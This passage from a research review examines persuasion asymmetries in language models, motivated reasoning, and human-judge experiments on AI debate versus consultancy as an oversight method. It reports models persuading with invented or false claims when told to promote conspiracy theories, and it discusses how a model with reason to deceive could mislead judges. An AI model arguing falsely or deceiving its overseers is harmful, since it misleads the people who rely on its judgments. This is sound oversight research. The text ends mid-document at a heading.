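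Two of the referees pointed out another weakness in the preference scale. People rate the candidates against each other, so a move towards Harris may mean they like Harris more or Trump less. Separate ratings of each candidate would show which effect the model had.

### Evidence, training and audience

If a model still persuades better for one side after researchers account for how much room participants had to move on the scale in each direction, three explanations remain. One side may have better evidence, the model's training may have made it more willing or able to argue for that side, or the audience may be easier to move in that direction.

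A model may have good reason to persuade better for one side if that side has better evidence. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments as false, so they should be harder for a model to defend using only accurate claims. Making the model equally persuasive for both sides would mean helping the false side. On a policy question, the side with more supporting facts may not have the better overall case, but a difference in persuasion could still reflect a real difference in the arguments.

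Training can affect how well a model argues even when the model doesn't refuse. A model arguing against its usual position would be expected to hedge and change the subject, as happens in Frantzi and colleagues' transcripts, but so would a model with few good arguments.

A model's persuasiveness may depend on what its audience thinks about AI as well as what they think about the issue. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. If conservatives are more likely than liberals to see chatbots as biased against them, the same arguments would work less well on conservatives, which is the opposite of the asymmetry Chen and colleagues found. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted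 AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political identity made no reliable difference.

The wording of the question can also affect the audience's answers. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's arguments moved opinion by 0.963 points on a seven-point scale when they supported a statement and 0.631 points when they opposed it. Supporting a statement did not always mean taking the liberal side, since the 29 statements included both "Genetic engineering of unborn babies should be allowed to eliminate disease" and "Genetic modification of unborn babies is unethical and dangerous". A political leaning in the model is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and people's general tendency to agree with statements is a better explanation. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment had 33 participants, who each took part six times,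 and lacked a control group that heard no argument. Researchers can test for the tendency to agree by giving half the participants a reversed version of each statement, such as "The minimum wage should stay where it is".

### Testing several models on both sides

Testing several models helps to separate these causes. For model $m$, the side asymmetry can be written as

$$S_m = b + l_m,$$

where $b$ is the average asymmetry across the models and $l_m$ is how far model $m$ departs from it. If researchers randomly assign participants to models as well as to sides, every model faces the same questions and a similar audience. Differences between the models' asymmetries must then come from the models themselves.

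Costello and colleagues ran this test in their fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four models. They allowed all the models to invent evidence but left the developers' safeguards in place. The table includes only the three models that usually followed their instructions.

| Model | Increase in belief when arguing for the theory | Decrease when arguing against it | Side asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
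| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | −9.2 |

Claude was more persuasive for conspiracy theories and Gemini against them. Their asymmetries differ by 15.3 points, with a rough 95% interval from 6 to 25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, was the most lopsided. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Better evidence against conspiracy theories cannot explain these differences between models, because the same evidence was available to all of them. Differences in audience cannot explain them either, because participants were randomly assigned to models.

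The comparison shows that persuasiveness depends on the model, but not exactly why. Gemini may have been less persuasive when promoting the theories because it was trained to be reluctant to do so, since it failed to follow that instruction in 12% of conversations. Its arguments may also have been weaker, or it may have been less persuasive because 89% of its claims on that side were false, compared with 41% of Claude's. But Grok was almost as persuasive as Claude, even though 82% of Grok's claims were false.

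In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all four models had asymmetries in the same direction, between 9.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Most of this asymmetry seems to be in $b$, the part the models share. It could come from better arguments for the liberal position, an audience that was easier to move that way, or a political leaning the models share because developers train them on similar text and use similar methods to shape their behaviour. Testing a fifth model trained in the same way would not show which explanation is right. Lin and colleagues' experiment has the same problem with accuracy. All 12 additional models were less accurate when arguing for Trump, which could mean that fewer true claims supported Trump or that the models had learned from similar sources.

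To separate the shared causes, researchers have to vary something other than the model. If they randomly assign people within different audiences, such as equally undecided Democrats and Republicans, to read one side or the other, an asymmetry caused by the audience should differ between the groups. If skilled human writers argue both sides and show the same asymmetry as the models, a leaning acquired in training is unlikely to be the main cause. And if every writer and model must use only the same balanced set of facts, differences in the available evidence should have less effect.

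These tests work better for factual questions than for moral ones. In a debate on the minimum wage, researchers can balance the facts about employment and prices, but they have no independent way to balance the moral reasons. If people and models all persuade every audience more easily of one moral position, that position may have the better case. It may also be the one that the human persuaders, the audiences and the people who wrote the models' training text all grew up with.

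## Prior attitudes and motivated reasoning in people who hear both sides

Even if two AI debaters are equally persuasive, the judge's prior attitude, meaning their opinion before hearing any argument, may decide the result. Someone who has supported a higher minimum wage for years may accept arguments for it too easily and look for faults in the arguments against it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. If this is strong enough, a balanced debate could push supporters and opponents further apart. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about how often this happens.

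### Evidence that mixed arguments push people apart

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, selected 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of both. Students thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. When asked at the end how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

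These numbers are the students' own estimates of how much their opinions had changed. A supporter who has just written an essay on the flaws in the opposing study may feel more convinced while holding the same opinion as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found that people reported that their views on capital punishment had moved further apart, but comparisons of ratings from before and after mostly failed to show the same pattern. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally makes moderate opinions more extreme. They distinguished this from neutral people forming a moderate opinion.

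Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought that earlier experiments had used arguments too dull to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from campaign groups and political parties. In two experiments with 262 students in total, each student read four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action, with instructions to be fair. The students who knew most about politics, and those with the strongest opinions, spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When asked to list their thoughts, students had more to say about opposing arguments, and nearly all of it was critical.

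Taber and Lodge measured students' opinions with the same six questions before and after the students read arguments, then calculated how differences in the first ratings carried over to the second. Among the best-informed third of students who read about affirmative action, two people who started 10 points apart ended about 12.7 points apart on average. Among students with the weakest opinions, the difference barely changed. But there was no control group, and committed students might have become more extreme just from thinking about affirmative action for several minutes.

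### Evidence that both sides move the same way

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the capital punishment experiment and randomly assigned participants to different evidence. Each participant read two invented studies, which could support deterrence, contradict it or be inconclusive. A later *Errata* note gives the number of participants as 686 and slightly changes some estimates, but the conclusions stay the same.

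Reading two studies in favour of deterrence, rather than two against it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Support for capital punishment rose by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, but the opponents' figure combines two estimates that are each indistinguishable from zero.

The experiment also included the original mixture of one study on each side. Compared with participants who read two inconclusive studies, those who read this mixture increased their belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points in both camps, though only the opponents' increase was statistically significant. Yet when participants who read the mixture estimated their own change, their answers suggested that the two camps had moved apart, as the students' answers had in 1979. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points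 in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 3.1 points against it.

| Study | Measure of change | Comparison group | Result with mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | Participants' own estimates | None | Both camps reported becoming more extreme |
| Taber and Lodge | Ratings before and after | None | Informed and committed participants moved apart |
| Guess and Coppock | Ratings afterwards, adjusted for earlier ones | Participants randomly assigned other evidence | Both camps moved the same way, by small amounts |

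Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments, one on gun control and one on the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the evidence. In the gun control experiment, evidence against stricter laws lowered support for them by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. That survey took place soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, when unwelcome evidence was likely to harden opinion if it ever does.

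In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) also argues, using 23 survey experiments, that information moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction and by about the same amount, so they still disagree afterward. Coppock applies this claim to arguments and evidence, and treats messages about which party or group supports a policy as a separate case.

The newer experiments show the average effect of mixed evidence more reliably, because they measured opinion directly and had a comparison group. But they don't cover every kind of debate, and Guess and Coppock suggest that people's opinions might still move apart when opponents insult each other or argue face to face. In their capital punishment experiment, both camps preferred the study that agreed with them, as in 1979, so people can evidently move towards an argument's conclusion even when they think little of the argument.

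### Moving apart without motivated reasoning

Suppose mixed evidence does push two people apart. This could happen even if both of them reason correctly from what they believe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how. If someone believes a claim with probability $p$, their probability $p'$ after hearing a debate satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times L.$$

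Here $L$ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely they think they would be to hear those arguments if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

One person thinks there is an 80% chance that capital punishment deters murder, and another thinks the chance is 20%. If both treat the debate as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of deterrence, the first person's odds rise from 4 to 8 (a probability of 89%) and the second's from 0.25 to 0.5 (33%). Both have moved towards the claim, as in Coppock's account, but they still disagree.

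People who hear the arguments for and against deterrence may trust different sources. Each argument has a likelihood ratio, and a person can multiply the two ratios if the arguments are independent.

| Starting probability | Ratio for the argument in favour | Ratio for the argument against | Combined ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 20% | 2 | 1/3 | 1/1.5 | 14% |

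Both people learn something from each side. But one finds the source in favour of deterrence more reliable, so for that person the debate counts as 1.5 to 1 in favour. The other finds the source against it more reliable, so the debate counts as 1.5 to 1 against. Although they heard the same debate and applied the same rule, the gap between them grew from 60 percentage points to about 71.

Two people may have good reasons for trusting sources to different degrees, such as experience of which sources have been right before. Or one of them may trust a source because it supports what they want to believe, which would be motivated reasoning at an earlier step, when they decide which sources to trust. The final probabilities are the same in both cases, so an experimenter who sees only that the gap between the two people's probabilities has widened cannot tell which happened.

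Taber and Lodge accept that it can be reasonable to give weight to a carefully formed opinion. But they object that Bayes' rule requires people to assess new evidence independently of their existing belief, and that someone who reads all evidence as support for that belief can never learn from the evidence. They are right that such a person can't learn, but the independence requirement is too strong, because background knowledge can help people judge whether a study is sound. For example, a study reporting that smoking prevents lung cancer deserves extra checking because so much other evidence contradicts it.

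People who move in the same direction may still be engaging in motivated reasoning. A person who would have moved 10 points after a fair assessment may move only 3 because they resist the conclusion. Motivated reasoning is even harder to identify on value questions, because people can disagree about how much fairness to employers matters, and there may be no single likelihood ratio that they all ought to use.

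### Warnings that the AI is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests the role of trust by varying it at random. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that conflicts with the view of most academic economists, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party. The strongest version of this message added information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

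Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of participants who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who received the warning still moved towards the model's position on average.

Participants who were warned also wrote more and argued back more than the control group. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, in which a threat to people's party makes them defend their existing view. But someone with no stake in the answer might also question a source more closely after learning that it is biased. Other results add little support for motivated reasoning. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief matched the position of the participant's party, and the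 effect was not significantly larger among strong partisans. Those comparisons used smaller groups, however, and could have missed a moderate difference.

Trust can also make people more receptive. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants all read the same argument against their own position. They were more open to it when they believed an AI system had written it, partly because they saw AI as better informed and less intent on persuading them. This advantage may shrink if more people see AI systems as politically biased.

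In an AI debate, the same model often argues both sides. A judge who distrusts AI in general would then discount both arguments and stay closer to their original view. A judge who thinks models lean left might discount only the arguments for the liberal side, and so could reach a conservative verdict even when the arguments are evenly matched.

### AI conversations that present both sides

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues tested conversations that argued one side, both sides or neither. The 1,523 American participants each considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned them to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation. They instructed some models to argue for the conservative or liberal side, which they call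 steering. Other models had a measured leaning on the topic but no instruction to argue for it, and one had instructions to present both sides.

Steered conversations moved opinion towards the model's side by an estimated 10.6 percentage points compared with unsteered ones, which had no detectable effect. The both-sides conversation had no detectable effect either. Compared with no conversation, it multiplied the odds of taking the conservative side by 1.03 (90% interval 0.84 to 1.27). If half of the control group took that side, this interval would correspond to roughly 46% to 56% of the both-sides group.

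Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that these two groups would be equivalent. Elsewhere in the study, they treated a factor of 1.25 as the smallest effect that mattered. The interval for the both-sides conversation reaches 1.27, so it narrowly fails an equivalence test by that standard. The conversation probably had little effect on the average opinion, but the result does not quite rule out a meaningful one.

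People also changed their views less when a model argued against their own party's position. The researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they want the result replicated. Limited room for change probably doesn't explain it, since people who already agree with their party usually have less room to move towards its position. The result could reflect motivated reasoning, lower trust in a model that seems to favour the other party, or existing knowledge of the arguments on one's own side.

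Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated the speaker's party from the position it argued for. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans write down an opinion on an issue they cared about, then discuss it with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

No version of the chatbot in this experiment detectably changed participants' own positions on the issue, including the version from their own party. That version should have had a good chance of changing their minds if people resist arguments mainly because they come from the other party. However, participants had chosen the issue and written the statement themselves, which may have made their opinions unusually hard to change.

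The conversations did affect how participants saw the parties. Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one, initially averaged 47.5 points. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, a disagreeing one reduced the gap by 3.1 points, and an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced it by 5.3. These effects were gone when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later. A study that measures only hostility between groups could therefore report success even if nobody changed their view of the policy.

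Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked whether having to argue for the other side makes people more open-minded. Most of their 527 American participants argued either for or against their own view while a chatbot took the opposite position, so all of these conversations contained both sides.

Arguing against one's own view reduced hostility between the two sides less than defending it did, contrary to what the researchers expected, and it also moved opinions less. People who defended their own position moved further towards the other side, by 0.20 standard deviations. One explanation is that the chatbot made a better case for the opposing view than the participants could make themselves. The chatbot also gave people who argued against their own view arguments for what they already believed.

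Zhu and colleagues had also expected people who defended their own view to become more hostile towards the other side after a confrontational debate than after a cooperative discussion, but they found no significant difference. In this setting, at least, having to defend an opinion against an AI opponent did not stop people from moving towards the opponent's side.

### When an average of zero hides movement

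The average rating in a two-sided experiment can stay the same for different reasons. Suppose half the participants support a higher minimum wage and rate it 75 out of 100 on average, while the other half oppose it and rate it 25 on average. The last column is calculated assuming a standard deviation of 15 within each half.

| What the debate does | Supporters afterwards | Opponents afterwards | Overall average | Overall standard deviation |
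|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 25 | 50 | 29 |
| Pushes people apart | 81 | 19 | 50 | 34 |
| Brings people together | 69 | 31 | 50 | 24 |

A team that reports only the average would find no effect in any of the three cases. In Aldahoul and colleagues' study, the factor of 1.03 for the both-sides conversation combines Democrats, Independents and Republicans, so it shows that the overall balance of opinion changed little, but not whether the groups moved in opposite directions.

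The unsteered conversations in the same study had an average effect close to zero, but people seemed to respond less favourably to models that leaned against their own party. If the average is zero and this difference is real, some people must have moved towards the model's side and others away from it. However, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance.

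To test for opposite movements, researchers can let the effect of the debate depend on the prior attitude. If $P_i$ is person $i$'s rating beforehand, $D_i$ is 1 if they hear the debate and 0 if they are in the control group, and $\Delta_i$ is their change in rating, the model is

$$\Delta_i = a + bD_i + c(P_i-50) + d\,D_i(P_i-50) + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the part of the change that the other terms do not explain. The coefficient $b$ is the effect on someone who starts at 50. If $d$ is positive, the debate pushes people apart, and if it is negative, the debate brings them together. In the table, $b$ is zero throughout, while $d$ is 0.24 when people move apart and −0.24 when they come together.

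The control group is needed to estimate $c$, which measures how much people at different starting points would have changed anyway. Regression to the mean often makes $c$ negative, so a debate can appear to bring people together when it does not. Taber and Lodge's figure of 12.7 points for every 10 corresponds to $c + d = 0.27$, but without a control group they could not tell how much of this was due to the arguments.

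People with the same starting rating can move in opposite directions, and even this model may not detect it. Researchers can look for such movements by comparing how widely opinions vary with and without the debate. In Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment, support varied more among people who watched two videos by the older presenters, one on each side, than among those who watched two neutral videos (standard deviations of 2.09 and 1.64 on a seven-point scale). The wider spread could mean that some people moved away from the arguments, or that everyone moved in the same direction by different amounts.

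In the same experiment, the effect of hearing both sides depended on the question asked. Compared with the neutral videos, hearing both sides raised the minimum wage people wanted by 46 to 60 cents an hour among initial opponents, moderates and supporters. Yet it slightly lowered agreement with raising the minimum wage in all three groups, though these drops could be due to chance. Some videos mentioned particular wages, which may have influenced the amounts people named.

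### What to record about each judge

In an AI debate experiment, researchers need to measure each judge's attitude before the debate on the same scale they use afterwards, because a verdict alone shows little about how attitudes changed. If 60 of 100 judges favour a policy before the debate and 60 vote for it afterwards, the debate may have had no effect, or it may have changed equal numbers of minds in each direction.

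Experiments need a separate question about how certain people are of their views. Two people can both rate a policy 70 out of 100, one after years of thought and the other as a guess, and the first will probably be harder to persuade. A debate can also make someone much less sure of their rating without changing it, which the rating alone would miss.

Researchers should ask judges about their trust in the AI before the debate, because a judge who dislikes an argument may afterwards decide that its source was biased. They should ask how reliable the judge thinks the model is and whether the judge thinks it favours one side. A stronger test would randomly vary what judges learn about the source while keeping the arguments the same.

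Judges should also rate the arguments for each side separately. If supporters and opponents rate the same arguments in opposite ways, their prior attitudes are affecting their ratings. But these ratings cannot replace a measure of opinion, as the capital punishment experiment showed.

None of these measures identifies motivated reasoning by itself. To identify it, researchers have to vary how much people want a particular answer, or how much they want to be accurate, while giving them the same information. For example, they can pay half of the judges for a correct verdict, but only on questions with known correct answers.

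## Human judges of AI debates on contested factual claims

To find out whether debate can overcome a judge's prior attitude, researchers need questions that people already have opinions about and that have known correct answers. Carro and colleagues (2026) point out that subjects people feel strongly about often lack such answers. The COVID-19 pandemic is one exception, because people still disagree about masks and vaccines, but scientists have tested many specific claims about them.

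### Debates on COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They selected 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half had mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

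The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent about 11 minutes on a debate or a consultancy and answered again. Copies of GPT-4o acted as the two debaters or the single consultant over three rounds, and the judge could question them. The consultant's assigned answer was wrong about half the time. The models could quote from a set of web pages, some reliable and some not, but the judges could not open the pages themselves. The table shows the share of correct answers in 448 sessions of each kind.

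| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The overall lead is statistically significant, but the lead among sceptics is not ($p = 0.2$). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, so this does not mean that debate worked less well for sceptics. The groups differed in how they did with a consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. That difference may be due to chance. A regression testing whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's views gave an odds ratio of 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74, which includes the value of 1 that would mean no difference.

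The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the other judges at the start. Their general views on the pandemic evidently did not reliably predict whether they would be right about a specific claim, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome mistaken prior attitudes than the choice of judges suggests.

A more serious problem is that Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign judges to the two formats. All 68 judged the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more careful and practised judges. These judges were hardly more accurate beforehand, but care and practice may matter more once there are arguments to weigh. Comparing the same 51 people in both formats would remove the effect of selection, and randomising the order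 would control for practice.

The debater with the correct answer also had better evidence to quote. The researchers found reliable sources easily, but often had to search unreliable websites for pages that supported a false claim. This imbalance is realistic for claims about a well-studied disease, but it means that part of the truth advantage came from the choice of subject.

### Debates on unfamiliar science

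The human experiments by Carro and colleagues covered ten little-known developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. There were 507 participants across five conditions, and each judged only one session. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the second, which is false.

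The general belief mattered much more here than it did for COVID-19. In the main debate group, 62% of judges with a correct general belief began with the correct specific statement, compared with 20% of those with a mistaken one. Most judges probably cared little about the answer, and their average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100. The experiment therefore tests whether debate can correct a misconception, not whether it can overcome an opinion tied to someone's politics.

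Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. Comparing these changes could overstate the benefit of debate, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more wrong answers to correct. The final accuracies differ by 9 points, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to 24, so that comparison alone does not establish that debate was better than consultancy.

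Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points (interval 5 to 16), which is a more reliable estimate than the 16 points from the main group alone. The combined final accuracy is still not clearly higher than the consultancy group's (interval for the difference −2 to 22), mainly because the consultancy group was so small.

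A further 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. After the debate on the 1970s ban, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appeared to transfer, because this group did about as well as the main debate group. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, too wide to show that they did equally well.

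The answer key is also less reliable than the one for COVID-19. The researchers based the true statements on specialist sources but did not have experts check them. They mark as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ. A judge who rejected it for that reason would be scored as wrong.

### How debate improved accuracy

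Judges can become more accurate by correcting wrong answers or by keeping correct ones. The published figures let readers separate the two. In the table, the debate row for Carro and colleagues combines the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate.

| Experiment and format | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% (43 of 283) | 45% (74 of 165) |
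| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% (85 of 275) | 46% (79 of 173) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 16% (25 of 157) | 35% (58 of 167) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |

In neither experiment did debate correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did. Its advantage came from judges who were right at the start and stayed right. In the COVID-19 experiment, for example, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all debates and 22.9% of all consultancies.

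The results for individual consultants suggest why. When the consultant in the COVID-19 experiment argued against a judge's initial answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant frequently triggered resistance, but 60% of the judges whose answer it opposed switched to its answer. Judges this easy to persuade will correct many of their mistakes when the consultant is right, but will also give up many correct answers when it is wrong. In debates, where another model argued against the wrong answer, fewer judges gave up a correct one.

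### Confidence and calibration

A judge's mistake does more harm when the judge is certain, so researchers also measure calibration, which is how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when they are 80% confident.

The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number. If $p_i$ is the probability a judge gives to their own answer on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score over $N$ questions is

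$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After a consultancy, the judges would have scored better by saying 50% every time. Part of the gap between 0.231 and 0.335 arose because the debate judges were right more often. If both groups had stated a constant confidence equal to their own accuracy, they would have scored about 0.21 and 0.24. That difference of 0.03 is less than a third of the gap, so most of the gap comes from how well confidence matched accuracy. Judges were still overconfident after debates, particularly when they reported confidence above 80%.

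The absolute scores may make judges look worse than they were, because judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With two possible answers, nobody should be less than 50% sure of the one they chose, but a judge who is guessing might well enter 10. If the researchers read this as a 10% chance of being right, a correct guess would score 0.81. The problem affects both formats, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either score alone.

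Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with consultancy, where accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 in the main debate group, where it did. In a combined sample of people who had read a debate, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers given with confidence of at least 85. An overseer could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, but only 28% of verdicts would meet that threshold.

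### Stronger rivals than a consultant who is wrong half the time

The accuracy of consultancy depends on a number that the experimenter chooses. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If the consultant is right in a share $q$ of cases, the expected accuracy is

$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q).$$

This reaches debate's 70% when $q$ is about 0.7. A consultant that is right more often would beat debate, even if judges trusted it no more than they did in the experiment. Models that choose their own answers can easily be that reliable on questions like these. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weaker models answering alone were right about 80% of the time, well above the accuracy of people who had read a debate.

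Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that when debate beats a randomly assigned consultant, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They add that a more reliable consultant does not solve the problem. Because current models are mostly truthful, a judge who always believed the model would be more accurate than one using almost any oversight method, but would provide no oversight and would lose that accuracy as soon as a model had a reason to deceive.

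They propose measuring how much a format rewards a model for arguing for the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability a judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and $p_F$ the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that one. The agent score difference is

$$\log p_T - \log p_F.$$

The share of judges who agreed with the model in the end gives a rough estimate of its incentive to be honest in the COVID-19 experiment. A consultant won over 84% of judges with the right answer and 63% with the wrong one, a difference of $\log 0.84 - \log 0.63 = 0.29$. A debater won 70% of the time with the right answer and 30% with the wrong one, a difference of 0.85 on the same scale. A model trained to win would therefore have had a much stronger incentive to be honest in the debates. This result does not depend on how often the consultant is wrong, so it is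 better evidence for debate as a training method than the 10-point lead in accuracy. In a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, with 100 school mathematics problems and a model as judge, debate also had the highest score, and consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to answer alone.

Debate gives the judge arguments for both answers and lets the debaters attack each other's arguments. Neither human experiment tested whether the attacks matter, which would require a group of judges who read the case for each side without any replies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where the judge was a model, much of the benefit of debate remained when the two sides did not reply to each other. One-round debates, in which the debaters could not answer each other, were also about as useful as two-round debates. The result may not hold for other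 tasks. In preliminary tests on programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that adding a second consultant made no detectable difference for one pair of models and made the judge worse for another.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test with people. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a chatbot that they knew was usually right, and its first answer was correct on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were 71% accurate, so they would have done better to accept the chatbot's first answer every time.

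Half of the participants had also read a model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much they improved. They were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, but their Brier score was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). Reading both sides made people less likely to follow the chatbot, even when it was right. Recchia and colleagues did not include a live debate, so these results do not show whether one would have done better.

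### Several judges instead of one

Using several judges is another way to reduce the effect of an individual judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted before and after it. Under simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human condition.

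Voting makes the effect of a debate look larger than it is for individuals. If three judges are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If three judges vote independently and each is correct with probability $p$, the majority is correct with probability 0.425 at $p = 0.45$ and 0.648 at $p = 0.60$. An individual gain of 15 points becomes a group gain of about 22 because majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, and raises it when each is more likely to be right.

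Final accuracy is a fairer measure of whether voting helps. The rough 95% interval for weighted voting is 54% to 76%, which includes the 58.6% that individual judges achieved across the three debate groups. Weighted voting gave the correct answer in only two more of the 72 groups than majority voting did. The researchers also formed the groups from answers they had already collected, so a new experiment would be needed to confirm that confidence weighting helps.

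Discussion did not add to the accuracy people had gained from the debate. In one condition, two to four judges talked in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two language models that took opposite sides. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

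### What these methods can measure on value questions

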